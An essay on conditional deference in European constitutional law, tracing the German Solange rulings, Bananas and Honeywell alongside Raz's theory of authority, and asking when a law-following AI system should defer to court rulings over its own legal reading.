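# Conditional deference to courts: the Solange and Bosphorus rulings as a model for AI systems

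## What it means to defer to a court on conditions

Conditional deference is the practice of following another body's decisions without re-examining them, as long as that body meets a stated condition. European courts developed the practice in their dealings with one another. In 1974 the German Constitutional Court said it would keep checking European law against German fundamental rights "so long as" (in German, *solange*) Europe lacked comparable protection, and in 1986 it found that Europe now provided it. The European Court of Human Rights adopted a related rule in its 2005 *Bosphorus* judgment.

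A similar arrangement might suit AI systems, which now face questions of law when they act on people's behalf. Suppose a country's highest court has ruled, by a narrow majority, that the police may collect phone-location records without a warrant. A police department uses an AI system to draft and send its requests to phone companies. The system has processed the constitution, the precedents and the judgment, and its own reading matches that of the dissenting judges. An officer tells it to send a request without a warrant. The system can act on the court's reading or on its own. Anyone who wants to build law-following AI, meaning an agent that refuses to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, has to decide which reading the agent should act on, because the legality of this order depends on whose reading counts.

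### Agreeing, obeying and deferring

Deferring to a court's ruling means treating the question as settled for the purpose of acting, in the case the court decided and in later cases like it, whatever one privately believes. Deferring differs from agreeing, which means believing that the ruling states the law correctly, and from obeying, which means doing what the ruling orders.

Obeying, agreeing and deferring often occur separately. A company that loses a lawsuit may pay the damages, think the judges were wrong, and continue the same practice with every other customer until each of them sues. It has obeyed without agreeing or deferring. In *Defending Judicial Supremacy*, the legal theorists Alexander and Schauer (2000) give the opposite case of a driver who keeps to 55 miles per hour while loudly condemning any limit below 70. In the police example, the AI has no order to obey, because the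 court has only held that warrantless requests are lawful. The AI also disagrees with the ruling. The remaining question is whether it should defer, which it could do while telling the officer that it thinks the ruling is a mistake.

The usual reasons for deferring to a court are settlement, expertise and legitimacy. Settlement comes first because people who disagree about what a constitution requires cannot act together until someone settles the question. Alexander and Schauer treat this as one of law's chief functions, and they quote Justice Louis Brandeis's view that in most matters it is more important to settle a rule than to settle it correctly. The argument from expertise is that judges have legal training, hear both sides, see the evidence and correct one another on appeal. The argument from legitimacy is that a constitution gives courts the power to decide, under procedures that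 citizens can contest and change, but gives no such power to an AI or the company that trained it.

Different facts would undermine each reason for deferring to a court. If an AI understood constitutional law better than most judges, the argument from expertise would be weaker, but the arguments from settlement and legitimacy would not be affected. A government that filled a court with loyalists would destroy its legitimacy, but the court's rulings might still settle disputes effectively.

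### Raz on authority and clear mistakes

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of what following an authority involves, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In one of his examples, two people bring a quarrel to an arbitrator, who weighs the reasons on each side and decides. If the loser then treats the decision as one more reason to weigh alongside the old ones, the old reasons count twice, since the decision already reflects them, and the quarrel starts again. The decision must therefore replace the reasons the arbitrator was there to weigh. Raz calls this pre-emption. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, notes that Raz compares it to *res judicata*, the rule that the same parties may not reopen a matter once a competent court has decided it.

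Raz's justification for pre-emption is comparative. An authority is legitimate for a person if that person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by acting on their own judgement. The matter must also be one where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz acknowledged that many readers found this account implausible, modified parts of it and defended the rest.

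The comparison covers many decisions over time. Rocchè, in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, classes Raz's theory among those that recommend a procedure that is suboptimal in itself because it serves the goal best over time. Alexander and Schauer use much the same test when they compare the errors people make by treating settlements as conclusive with those they would make by judging each case for themselves. So even if the police AI were right about warrants, whether it should defer would depend on whether following the court or following its own judgment would lead to fewer errors across all the constitutional questions it meets.

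Placani objects that Raz requires people to be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, and that they often cannot, partly because what "right reason" demands is vague. Constitutional law is a good example, since nobody has a list of correct answers against which to check the court's judgments and the AI's. Placani concludes that Raz's test gives people reason only to act *as if* an authority were legitimate, not to believe that it is. This is a problem for a theory of legitimate authority, but less of one for a rule of conduct for an AI, because deference in the sense used here does not require belief.

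Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones to explain how people could detect some mistakes in a directive even if it replaces their own reasoning. When someone adds a long column of whole numbers and one decimal fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, even if the error is tiny. Another total might be wrong by several thousand but look ordinary, so that only repeating the addition would expose the error. An authority could still do its work if its clearly wrong directives did not bind, since people could spot them without going back over the underlying reasons. If *greatly* wrong directives did not bind, people would have to reconsider the reasons behind every directive to find them, and the authority would be useless. Raz claimed only that legitimate authority could stop at clear mistakes, and expressed no opinion on whether it does.

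Any rule about when an AI may stop deferring has to respect this difference. The German constitution abolishes capital punishment in one short sentence, so the text alone would show that a German judgment imposing a death sentence was wrong. The phone-records ruling may be a grave error, but to establish that, the AI would have to repeat the court's task of balancing privacy against public safety. A rule that allowed rebuttal whenever the AI found a serious error would therefore allow it whenever the AI disagreed strongly. An AI can repeat this balancing in seconds, but its speed does not make its result more reliable than the court's.

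An error must be serious as well as clear to justify disregarding a ruling. A judgment that misdates a statute contains a clear mistake, but no one would want an AI to disregard the ruling for that. Gur (2018), in *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons*, argues that serious errors pose a problem for Raz's idea of pre-emption. Even competent authorities make mistakes, and even good rules give bad results in unusual circumstances. Some of the resulting wrongs are so grave and obvious that a moral agent must refuse to comply. Nobody can list those cases in advance, and deciding whether a new case is one of them means weighing the reasons for and against compliance, which pre-emption was supposed to rule out. Gur still opposes weighing everything afresh, because self-serving bias, the habit of discounting distant consequences, and blindness to one's own biases would defeat much of the point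 of having law. The book instead proposes a settled law-abiding attitude, a middle course between pre-emption and weighing.

Grant (2017) takes a stricter view in *Reason and Authority in Administrative Law*, applying Raz's theory of authority to judges who review officials' decisions. Grant argues that a decision within an official's legitimate authority pre-empts the judge's view of the merits, so the judge may ask only whether the official had the power to decide, not whether the decision was reasonable. Under the same rule, an AI could question a court's jurisdiction but not the quality of its ruling. This rule would be easy to apply, but it would bind the AI to the death sentence in the German example if a court with jurisdiction had passed it.

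The rebuttable presumption, a familiar legal device, fits between these positions. Whoever applies one treats something as true until a defined kind of evidence shows otherwise. For example, many legal systems presume that a person missing for seven years is dead. It takes proof that the person is alive, not just a suspicion, to end the presumption. Such a rule has to specify what triggers the presumption, what evidence defeats it, and who must produce that evidence. Under a presumption of judicial correctness, the AI acts as if a court's ruling is right, even when its own reading of the law differs, unless someone or something rebuts the presumption.

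Rebuttal can work at two levels. A court-level condition tests the deciding court or its legal system as a whole, for instance its independence or its general record on rights. A case-level rebuttal withdraws deference from one ruling but not from the court in general. Both require some attention to substance. Perry (1989), in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty, and Legal Theory*, argued that people in institutions commonly rely on second-order reasons (reasons about how to treat other reasons) that do not exclude the merits in the way Raz describes, and that using them takes some familiarity with the underlying values. A presumption seems to be one of these reasons. Whoever applies it must understand a ruling well enough to notice a glaring fault, but must not decide the case again whenever they have a doubt.

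### Who has the last word on a constitution

Lower courts routinely follow the highest court. Americans have disputed for most of their country's history whether presidents, legislators and other officials must do so too. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), a case about Arkansas's resistance to school desegregation, the Supreme Court asserted that its interpretations of the Constitution bind every official. By the 1990s most scholars and officials thought nobody could accept this claim as stated. Alexander and Schauer defended the claim in *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation* (1997).

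Their argument is that people should obey a constitution even where they think it morally mistaken, because it settles what is to be done. But a constitution whose meaning is disputed settles little until somebody decides what it means. So the reason for obeying a mistaken constitution is also a reason for obeying a mistaken interpretation of it. This position is known as judicial supremacy.

On the other side, Michael Stokes Paulsen's *The Most Dangerous Branch* (1994) defended the executive's power to interpret the law for itself. The broader view, that each branch of government reads the constitution independently, has some support in the text, which gives the judiciary no priority in interpretation. It also has a mixed history. Abraham Lincoln relied on it when he refused to treat the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which denied citizenship to Black Americans, as binding on everyone, but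 so did the Southern officials whose defiance led to *Cooper*. Other critics, including Mark Tushnet, fear that judicial supremacy would cut short public argument about what a constitution means.

In their 2000 reply, Alexander and Schauer conceded a good deal. They accepted that neither the text nor the framers' intentions made the Supreme Court the supreme interpreter. But they denied that this decides the matter, since no text can establish its own authority or that of its interpreter. To show this, they wrote a constitution naming themselves as supreme interpreters, signed it, and declared it effective on publication. It met all its own conditions for validity but bound nobody, because nobody accepted it. They answered Tushnet that Britain, New Zealand and Israel argue about the same great questions without a single written constitution. They also withdrew their earlier description of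 the inquiry as non-empirical, because whether supremacy produces better results than its rivals depends on facts, and they had few to offer. Schauer, in later work of his own, summarised the 1997 article as showing that settlement "may provide one reason" for judicial supremacy.

That more modest claim is probably the right one to apply to AI. The settlement argument does not distinguish between courts, since a court controlled by the government can settle a question as firmly as an independent one. It supports a presumption in favour of courts, but deciding when the presumption should fail requires other grounds. Paulsen's side offers an AI less freedom than it might seem to. It gives interpretive power to branches of government because the constitution created them as branches, and an AI holds no such office. If that view is correct, the police department's system faces competing readings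 from the court and the executive, but still has no standing to prefer its own.

### Three courts and the limits of amendment

Europe has several top courts with no agreed order among them, unlike the single top court in the American dispute. The German Constitutional Court, in Karlsruhe, decides whether acts of German public authority respect the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution, and individuals can complain to it directly about violations of their fundamental rights. The EU Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, is the European Union's highest court. It rules on the meaning and validity of EU law, often because a national judge has asked, and it holds that EU law prevails over conflicting national law. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is separate from the EU. It hears complaints against states from people who have first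 tried the national courts. None of the three can quash another's judgments, so each has had to decide how far to trust the others.

Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, often called the eternity clause, sets the outer limit of the German court's trust. It forbids any amendment that would affect certain principles, among them human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into federal states. According to Wendel, in *Constitutional Core Areas and European Law*, its original purpose was to prevent the return of a totalitarian regime. A large enough majority can override an ordinary constitutional ruling by amending the constitution, but only replacing the Basic Law can override a ruling that rests on Article 79(3). France's Constitutional Council also recognises a core of constitutional identity, but there an amendment can override it.

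The German court holds that the country's membership of the EU must stay within these principles, and claims the right to decide, as a court of last resort, when EU law breaches them and so does not apply in Germany. An unamendable principle can be an unclear ground for rebuttal, even though it is fixed in advance and beyond political reach. Wendel complains of a "fog of identity". The court has derived from the principle of democracy a list of sensitive fields, including criminal law, public spending and education, in which further transfers of power to the EU might or might not be unconstitutional. A breach of such a principle could be a very large mistake and still take pages of contested reasoning to establish.

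Lang, Kovács and Kumm (2025), in *Re-Examining Solange I*, contrast this kind of fixed limit with the *Solange* approach, which they consider more flexible. Under *Solange*, the more seriously EU institutions take fundamental rights, the less closely the German court scrutinises EU law, so those institutions can earn deference by their conduct.

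## Solange I and II: the condition set in 1974 and found met in 1986

The *Solange* rulings began with an export licence for maize meal. In August 1967 the Frankfurt grain trader Internationale Handelsgesellschaft obtained a licence to export 20,000 tonnes by the end of the year. The European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, required a deposit for each licence. An exporter who did not use the licence in full lost some or all of the deposit, unless *force majeure* (an event outside the exporter's control, such as a war, an export ban or a shipwreck) had prevented the export. In October the German finance ministry reimposed a levy that made further exports unprofitable, and the firm stopped after about 11,487 tonnes. The German agency that ran the scheme then kept DM 17,026.47 of the deposit.

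*Solange I in the Mirror of Time* (Lang 2025), an archival study of the case, explains that the Community required the deposit because it supported grain prices and needed to know how much grain traders would really move across its borders. Officials could learn little from licences if the holders lost nothing by leaving them unused. The Frankfurt Administrative Court, where the firm sued, nevertheless thought the scheme unconstitutional. It saw the deposit as a fine on people who had done nothing wrong, and thought a duty to report unused licences would have worked just as well.

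The Frankfurt judges first asked the EU Court of Justice whether the rules were lawful. The EU Court of Justice (1970) upheld them in December 1970, and went well beyond the question by holding that Community law prevails even over the principles of a national constitution. It added that it would itself protect fundamental rights as unwritten principles of Community law, drawing on the member states' shared constitutional traditions. Lang finds its examination of those rights unconvincing because the court mostly defended the scheme, did not set out which rights it touched or how it hurt the firm, and called licence applications voluntary although nobody could trade without one. The Frankfurt court was not persuaded either, and in November 1971 it put the same scheme before the German Constitutional Court.

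### What the Community lacked in 1974

In its first *Solange* order (*Solange I-Beschluß*, 29 May 1974), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described Community law and German law as independent systems existing side by side. The EU Court of Justice could not decide with binding effect whether a Community rule was compatible with the Basic Law, and the German court could not decide whether such a rule was compatible with the Community's treaties. Both courts had a duty to seek agreement between the two systems, and a conflict arose only where they failed to find it.

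To decide which side should then prevail, the judges turned to Article 24 of the Basic Law, which allowed Germany to transfer sovereign powers to international institutions by ordinary statute. Reading it together with the rest of the constitution, they held that such a statute could not let the Community change the constitution's basic structure, of which fundamental rights were an essential part. How far Germany could leave the protection of rights to the Community therefore depended on the protection the Community offered.

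The judges found that the Community had no directly elected parliament with legislative powers to which its other lawmaking bodies were politically accountable. It also had no codified catalogue of fundamental rights whose content was as reliable and clear for the future as the Basic Law's. They acknowledged that the EU Court of Justice's decisions had so far favoured rights, but they did not think case law alone gave enough certainty. They would keep reviewing Community law as long as it lacked a catalogue "decided on by a parliament and of settled validity" that was adequate compared with the German one.

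Later commentators have criticized this condition. Mayer (2025), in *A Parallel Legal Universe*, observes that the Community's lawmaking bodies still do not answer fully to the European Parliament. The demand showed either a misunderstanding of how Europe legislates or a wish to ask for the impossible. The political scientist Alter (2025), in *So Long as We Are a Constitutional Democracy*, objects that an elected parliament and a written catalogue do not ensure that rights are protected. This seems right, as plenty of states have had both and ignored them. Still, an outsider could check the condition, since the judges could see whether a catalogue existed without reading every judgment from Luxembourg.

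### Inapplicable but not invalid

A German court that objected to a Community rule first had to ask the EU Court of Justice what the rule meant and whether it was valid. If it still concluded that the rule, as the EU Court interpreted it, conflicted with a fundamental right in the Basic Law, it could not set the rule aside itself and had to refer the question to the German Constitutional Court. The Constitutional Court justified reserving this decision for itself by analogy with German statutes. Under the Basic Law, no ordinary court may disregard a statute because it thinks the statute unconstitutional, and the Constitutional Court held that Community law deserved the same protection from individual judges.

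The duty to ask first gave the EU Court a chance to remove the objection by interpretation, which helped in the maize case. The EU Court had read *force majeure* broadly, to cover unusual events outside the trader's control whose effects the trader could have avoided only through disproportionate sacrifice. The German judges treated that reading as binding and found it matched their own principle of proportionality.

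Even after a reference, the German Constitutional Court could not declare a Community rule invalid. It could only find the rule inapplicable, which barred German authorities and courts from applying it to the extent that it conflicted with a fundamental right. The rule would remain law in other member states, such as France and Italy. The court could review only acts of German public power, but these included a German agency's application of a Community regulation.

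The dissenting judges thought this distinction "exhausts itself in the use of different words". Alter reports that legal commentators at the time also saw it as bogus, though it has since become accepted. Lang defends it, arguing that a finding of inapplicability concerns only the relation between one state and the Community. The dissenters were right about the effect within Germany, where the maize exporter would have recovered its money under either label. But the difference was real for a trader in Rotterdam, although a common grain market would soon suffer if one of its largest members stopped applying the rules. The distinction also applies to an AI that openly declines to help carry out a ruling, since its refusal leaves the ruling in force for everyone else.

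The exporter still lost. The judges compared the deposit to the security that businesses routinely put up in risky private contracts, and so refused to call it a penalty. The scheme regulated how traders carried on their occupation, and German constitutional law gives legislators more freedom over that than over the choice of occupation. The judges also found the scheme indispensable for the managed market of the time. They reached this result unanimously, although they had split five to three on whether they could examine the scheme at all.

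### The case for not reviewing

Judges Rupp, Hirsch and Wand would have rejected the reference as inadmissible. According to Mayer's detailed account, they read Article 24 as a promise to recognise what the new institutions did, as well as a permission to create them. They argued that Germany had given up national control of Community acts when it joined, and that Community law would fragment along national lines if each state's constitutional court could exempt its own country.

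The dissenters agreed with the majority that the transfer of power had limits. A body that received German sovereign powers had to respect the same basic principles as the German state, including the core of fundamental rights. But they thought the Community already respected them. The EU Court, its highest court, treated rights as part of the law, people could enforce them there, and the values behind them were largely the same as those behind the Basic Law. The dissenters cited two of that court's rulings, *Stauder*, a 1969 case on the rights of a welfare recipient, and *Nold*, delivered fifteen days before *Solange I*. They did not object to the lack of a written catalogue of rights, because case law already protected those rights.

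They also made a narrower procedural argument. German courts used Article 100(1) of the Basic Law to refer German statutes for review, and a Community regulation was not an act of German public authority. They said the court's role as guardian of the constitution did not entitle it to create jurisdiction for itself, however urgent the need.

The judges disagreed about whether the German court had any power of review and, separately, about how well the Community already protected rights. A judge who shared the dissenters' view of the evidence could have accepted the power and still declined to use it. The German government came close to this position. Lang found that the government had already used the phrase "so long as" in its submission of February 1973, where it argued that the Basic Law's rights limit the powers Germany can transfer to a body without comparable rights. But the government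 also argued that the EU Court had given comparable protection in the maize case, and that the reference was inadmissible.

The European Commission considered bringing proceedings against Germany over the ruling. According to Mayer, the matter ended in November 1975 with a letter from the Commission's president, who expected that the danger to European law would never materialise.

### The mushroom licence

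The German court started to retreat before the Community had met the 1974 condition. In 1979 it expressly left open whether the *Solange I* principles still applied in full. In 1981, as Alter recounts, it suggested that rights might be safe enough without a formal catalogue and a democratic parliament. The case that settled the question arose from a decision in July 1976, when the authorities refused an importer a licence to bring 1,000 tonnes of preserved mushrooms from Taiwan into Germany. They refused it under Community rules that protected European producers.

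The importer lost in the Frankfurt Administrative Court and appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, which asked the EU Court of Justice whether the rules were valid. In May 1982 the EU Court found nothing wrong with them. The importer complained that the EU Court had not dealt with essential facts in the importer's submissions, and demanded that the case be referred either back to the EU Court or to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Federal Administrative Court refused both. The importer then brought a constitutional complaint, which the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously rejected in *Solange II* (1986).

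They had to decide first whether the EU Court of Justice was a proper court in the eyes of the German constitution. Article 101(1) of the Basic Law guarantees people the court that the law assigns to their case, which the English translation calls a "statutory court". The German judges held that the EU Court qualified, for these reasons:

- The Community treaties established it, and law fixed its jurisdiction and procedure in advance.
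- It decided legal questions by legal standards, and in principle its decisions were final.
- Its members had duties of independence and impartiality, and a legal status that protected their personal independence.
- Its procedure guaranteed parties a hearing, suitable means of bringing and defending a claim, and expert assistance of their own choosing.

The German statute approving the treaties had made the EU Court part of the judicial system that served people in Germany, so a German court could violate a litigant's constitutional rights by arbitrarily refusing to refer a question to it. In April 1987 the German Constitutional Court enforced this right against the Federal Tax Court, which had refused to follow the EU Court's case law. Conditional deference therefore restrained the Constitutional Court and also led it to act against other German judges who would not defer.

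The judges relied mainly on the treaties and on the EU Court's statute and rules of procedure to establish that the court was independent. Nobody in 1986 suggested that practice in Luxembourg departed from these texts. When someone does suggest this, the texts are weak evidence, because a government can capture a court without changing the written guarantees of its independence.

The judges held firmly to a test of the EU Court as a whole when they dealt with the complaint about ignored submissions. They did not investigate whether it had overlooked the importer's facts. They said that even if it had, this would not show that it generally denied parties a fair hearing, and only a general denial could call into question whether its rulings still bound German courts. In this report's terms, the judges applied a court-level condition and did not allow case-level rebuttal, so a litigant could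 suffer a real procedural wrong at the EU Court and have no remedy at the German Constitutional Court.

### The two formulas compared

In 1986 the judges held that they would no longer review Community legislation against the Basic Law's fundamental rights so long as the Communities, and in particular the case law of the EU Court, "generally ensure effective protection" of fundamental rights. That protection had to be "substantially similar" to what the Basic Law requires unconditionally, and had generally to safeguard the essential content of the rights. References from German courts on this ground became inadmissible. In the 1974 ruling, "so long as" had instead set how long the judges would continue to review Community legislation.

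| | *Solange I* (1974) | *Solange II* (1986) |
|---|---|---|
| What continues "so long as" the stated situation lasts | German review of Community legislation | German restraint |
| What the Community must provide | A catalogue of rights decided on by a parliament and of settled validity | Effective protection in general, in particular through the EU Court's case law |
| The German yardstick | The Basic Law's catalogue of rights | The protection the Basic Law requires unconditionally |
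| How close the match must be | "Adequate in comparison" | "Substantially similar", with the essential content of rights generally safe |
| What can open review | One rule that a German court believes violates one right | Signs that protection has in general clearly fallen below the required level |
| A reference from a German court | Admissible and necessary | Inadmissible |

The 1986 ruling shifted the burden of proof, although neither formula mentions one. In 1974 the Community had to produce a catalogue of fundamental rights to earn deference. Until it did, a German court needed only to be convinced that a particular rule breached a particular right. From 1986, anyone who wanted review had to show that the whole system was failing to protect rights. The mushroom importer had claimed a breach of its freedom of occupation but had not shown that the EU Court was generally unwilling or unable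 to protect that freedom, so the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether the mushroom rules breached it. In the 1974 maize case, the judges had at least examined the scheme and ruled on the firm's claim.

The standard of equivalence also changed. In 1974 the judges wanted to compare two texts. In 1986 they accepted that protection built up case by case might still have gaps where the EU Court had not yet ruled on a right or principle that the Basic Law recognises. They gave decisive weight to the EU Court's "attitude of principle", to the legal links between Community law, national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights, and to the practical importance that rights had gained in the EU Court's decisions. The Community could also balance rights against its own objectives and reach results that a German court might not. Later courts, including the European Court of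 Human Rights in *Bosphorus*, adopted this sense of equivalent protection.

The judges relied mostly on case law as evidence. They started with a ruling from the Community's early years, in which the EU Court refused to consider German constitutional rights, and followed its later decisions through *Stauder* and the maize case to *Nold*. In *Nold*, the EU Court said it could not allow measures incompatible with rights that the member states' constitutions recognise and guarantee. By 1986 it had also dealt with property, religious freedom, equal treatment, family life, retroactive laws, double punishment and the right to a hearing.

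The Community still had no catalogue of fundamental rights of its own that a parliament had enacted. The judges said that the requirement was satisfied "in all the circumstances", and pointed to two substitutes. All the original member states had by now joined the European Convention on Human Rights with their parliaments' approval, and in April 1977 the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission had promised in a Joint Declaration to respect fundamental rights. The judges now said that the 1974 order had never made an elected parliament with full legislative powers a constitutional requirement, and had only described the state of the Community at the time.

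That last point is defensible, because the 1974 formula mentions a parliament only as the body that must decide on the catalogue. The treatment of the catalogue is more strained. The Joint Declaration has two short operative paragraphs and lists no rights. The Convention does list rights, but the Community was not a party to it. Taken literally, the 1974 condition had not been met in 1986. The judges looked instead to the catalogue's purpose, which was reliable protection, and found that the Community had achieved this by another route. They could do so because they had written the condition and also judged whether it had been met. Someone applying a condition that others wrote would have far less excuse for revising it this way.

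The German court kept its power of review in 1986. It said it would "no longer exercise" its jurisdiction, which implies that it still had some. Mayer stresses this continuity against the common view of *Solange II* as the pro-European opposite of *Solange I*. In Mayer's account, the dissenters of 1974 had denied that the power existed, but the unanimous court of 1986 retained it. The *Bananas* ruling later spelled out how hard it would be to get the court to use this power again, while *Honeywell* and *PSPP* concerned a separate ground of review.

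### Did the threat change the EU Court's behaviour?

Many lawyers believe that *Solange I* made the EU Court of Justice take rights seriously so that the German court would defer to it. In 2025, the German international law journal *ZaöRV* published a special issue for the ruling's fiftieth anniversary, and its contributors disagree about how much of this story is true.

Avbelj (2025), in *Solange I Between Constitutional Mimesis and Originality*, reads the 1974 Solange I ruling as constructive criticism and contrasts it with the approach of the Italian Constitutional Court, which set up national rights as a mainly defensive limit on European law. The German court instead told the Community what it could do to end the review. Alter similarly argues that the German court combined a threat to leave European law unapplied in Germany with a reward, since it would put its own authority behind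 the EU Court once it was satisfied. Alter adds that German pressure was only one of several forces behind the EU Court's case law on rights.

The EU Court began recognising fundamental rights before *Solange I*, which weakens the claim that the German ruling caused it to do so. It recognised them in *Stauder* in 1969 and again in the maize case in 1970. It decided *Nold* on 14 May 1974, and *Solange I* followed on 29 May. Ulrich Everling, a former judge of the EU Court, concluded from this sequence that the causal claim was a legend, and thought that threats from a national court would if anything make his colleagues more stubborn. Mayer sees "not much solid evidence" for the claim. The dissenters in *Solange I* cited an advance copy of *Nold*, so the German judges already had the ruling that their successors would praise twelve years later as the essential step.

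The political scientist William Phelan, whose side Lang takes in this debate, argues, however, that the threat of national review put pressure on the EU Court from the 1960s, before any national court had carried it out. In 1965 and 1967 the Italian and German constitutional courts left open whether they would test Community law against national rights. Robert Lecourt and Pierre Pescatore, two leading judges of the EU Court, later wrote that such challenges were a reason for their court to protect rights itself. Pescatore also recalled in a 2003 interview that before *Solange I*, at Lecourt's request, he had a long conversation with Walter Seuffert, who presided over the German judges in the case, and tried unsuccessfully to win him over.

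Lang infers that the EU Court may have written *Nold*, and perhaps timed it, with the German ruling in view. Lang notes that it was the first judgment in which the EU Court drew on the European Convention on Human Rights as well as on national constitutions, which might have been an answer to the complaint about a missing catalogue of rights. This is possible, but nobody knows what Pescatore and Seuffert said to each other about rights, and the German judges' personal files on the case remain closed until 2034. A simpler explanation for the use of the Convention is that it bound all the original member states only from May 1974, when France joined it.

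The evidence is much better for the Joint Declaration of 1977. The historian Bill Davies, whose archival work Lang reports, found that the idea came from a conversation between the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and Gerhard Reischl, a German Advocate General at the EU Court (an official who advises its judges on cases). They were looking for ways to appease the German Constitutional Court, and the declaration was meant in part to supply the parliamentary catalogue of rights that court had asked for. It looked to the public like an initiative of the European Parliament. In 1986 the German judges accepted the declaration as proof of the Community's progress, although politicians had devised it partly to satisfy them. It still had practical value, because the EU Court could now point to political backing when it enforced rights.

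*Hauer*, decided on 13 December 1979, concerned a landowner whom German officials had refused permission to plant vines. The German court that referred the case had criticised the EU Court's record on rights and announced that it would take the matter to the constitutional court in Karlsruhe next. The EU Court examined the landowner's rights far more closely than it had the maize exporter's. It cited the Joint Declaration and warned that tests drawn from one country's constitution would destroy the unity of the common market. The judges in Luxembourg knew of the explicit threat, and their reasoning moved towards what the constitutional court had asked for in *Solange I*. They also had their own reasons to change, since national courts would not accept the supremacy of Community law for long if it left people without rights.

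On this evidence, the German threat probably hastened and strengthened the EU Court's protection of rights but did not start it. Its clearest effect was on politicians. Its influence on later events, such as the EU's adoption of a binding Charter of Fundamental Rights, is harder to trace. The Charter looks like the catalogue the German judges wanted in 1974, but Mayer attributes it to a German coalition government that took office in 1998 looking for a new European project, long after *Solange II* had removed the pressure.

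Mayer also doubts that the change in doctrine has helped litigants much. The maize exporter, the mushroom importer and the landowner in *Hauer* all lost. The EU Court has very rarely annulled European legislation for violating fundamental rights, though it did so in 2014 with the directive on retaining communications data. This could be because European legislation seldom violates rights, or because the Court seldom acts when it does. Under the 1986 test, German courts have little occasion to determine which explanation is right.

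## How the German court used its reserved power after 1986

After *Solange II*, the German Constitutional Court took fourteen years to explain what would make it review European legislation for breaches of fundamental rights again. In its 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, the court kept the 1986 formula but added that it guaranteed rights "in co-operation with" the EU Court of Justice. It also said it would check whether European institutions stayed within the powers the member states had given them. Some lower-court judges concluded that the review of rights had resumed.

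German politicians wrote the court's condition into the constitution. The December 1992 version of Article 23 of the Basic Law commits the country to a European Union whose protection of rights is "essentially comparable" to Germany's own. This meant that later judges could no longer drop the standard, though they could still interpret it.

### Bananas

The Frankfurt Administrative Court, which had started the maize case, tested the position in 1996 in a case about banana imports. Most bananas sold in Germany came from outside the Community and its partner countries, and a protocol let a large quantity in duty-free. In July 1993 the Community replaced this with a common regime that favoured growers in its own territories and in certain African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. It set a quota for other imports, at first two million tonnes a year, and charged more than eight times the in-quota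 duty on anything above it. The Atlanta group, 19 companies that had imported about 410,000 tonnes a year of the bananas now subject to the quota, lost a challenge to the regime at the EU Court. It then argued that the rules violated its rights to property, freedom of occupation and equal treatment under the Basic Law, and the Frankfurt judges referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

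In its *Order of the Second Senate of 7 June 2000*, the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously refused to hear the case. It accepted that the Frankfurt judges had explained why they thought the banana rules unconstitutional. But it found that they had not shown that European protection of rights, above all in the EU Court's case law, had generally fallen below its 1986 level. Anyone who wanted review had to show this in detail by comparing German and European protection, as the Constitutional Court itself had done in *Solange II*.

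There was also evidence against the Frankfurt judges' claim. A month after their referral, the EU Court held in a related dispute that the European Commission must help importers through difficulties caused by the change in import rules. The Constitutional Court pointed this ruling out to the Frankfurt judges and thought they should then have seen that their submission was inadequate.

This is a very heavy burden. A banana importer can document what a quota did to its business, but it has no special knowledge of how judges in Luxembourg have treated rights over the past decade. The wording also leaves open whether a collapse in the protection of one right, such as property, would be enough, and no case has settled this because no litigant has met the test. The judges had a good reason to set the burden so high. If one disputed ruling could reopen review, every losing party with a plausible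 argument would ask the German court to hear its case again.

### Three kinds of review

The German court also claims two powers of review that do not depend on a general decline in rights. *Constitutional review of EU law after Honeywell*, a study in the *Common Market Law Review*, separates the three:

| | Fundamental rights | Powers (*ultra vires* review) | Constitutional identity |
|---|---|---|---|
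| What the court asks | Does the EU still protect rights to a comparable standard? | Has an EU body acted beyond the powers that the member states gave it? | Does an EU act touch the principles that Article 79(3) shields from amendment? |
| What a complainant must show | A general decline in protection | An obvious breach that shifts the balance of power significantly against the member states | In dignity cases, a violation in the individual case, set out in detail |
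| Level of the test | Court-level condition | Case-level rebuttal | Case-level rebuttal |
| Main rulings | *Solange II*, *Bananas* | *Honeywell*, *PSPP* | *Lisbon*, the 2015 arrest-warrant order |

In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* on the Treaty of Lisbon, which enlarged the EU's responsibilities, the court set out together its claims to review whether EU acts exceed the EU's powers and whether they violate Germany's constitutional identity. The judges argued that without such reviews they could not safeguard the basic political and constitutional structures of member states, which the treaty promised to respect. As in 1974, they did not let ordinary German courts exercise this kind of control on their own. They approved the treaty but stopped Germany from ratifying it until the legislature had given itself a greater say in later changes to EU powers.

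### *Honeywell*: the right to be wrong

A year later, the court had to apply its claim about EU powers. In 2003, an automotive supplier had hired unemployed people on fixed-term contracts under a German statute that let employers do this without giving a reason if the worker was at least 52. In *Mangold* (2005), the EU Court held that such a rule conflicted with an EU directive and with a general principle against age discrimination. One of the workers sued, and the Federal Labour Court followed *Mangold* and kept him in his job. The company complained that the EU Court had invented the principle and so exceeded its powers.

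The company lost. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the ruling, *The Mangold judgment of the European Court of Justice does not transgress Community competence* (2010), German judges must in principle treat the EU Court's reading of EU law as binding. Before they find that an EU body has exceeded its powers, they must give the EU Court a chance to interpret the treaties and rule on the act. The breach must also be manifest and cause a structurally significant shift of power away from the member states.

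The judges left open whether *Mangold* was legally defensible, because even indefensible judicial lawmaking would count as a serious enough breach only if it gave the EU a new power in practice. *Mangold* had not done so, since the directive had already brought age discrimination at work under EU law. The judges suggested that employers who had relied on the German statute could instead seek compensation from the German state.

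In Raz's terms, the mistake now had to be both clear and great. This leaves the EU Court what the German judges later called "a certain margin of error." The German court tolerates obvious mistakes of little consequence and serious mistakes that are open to argument.

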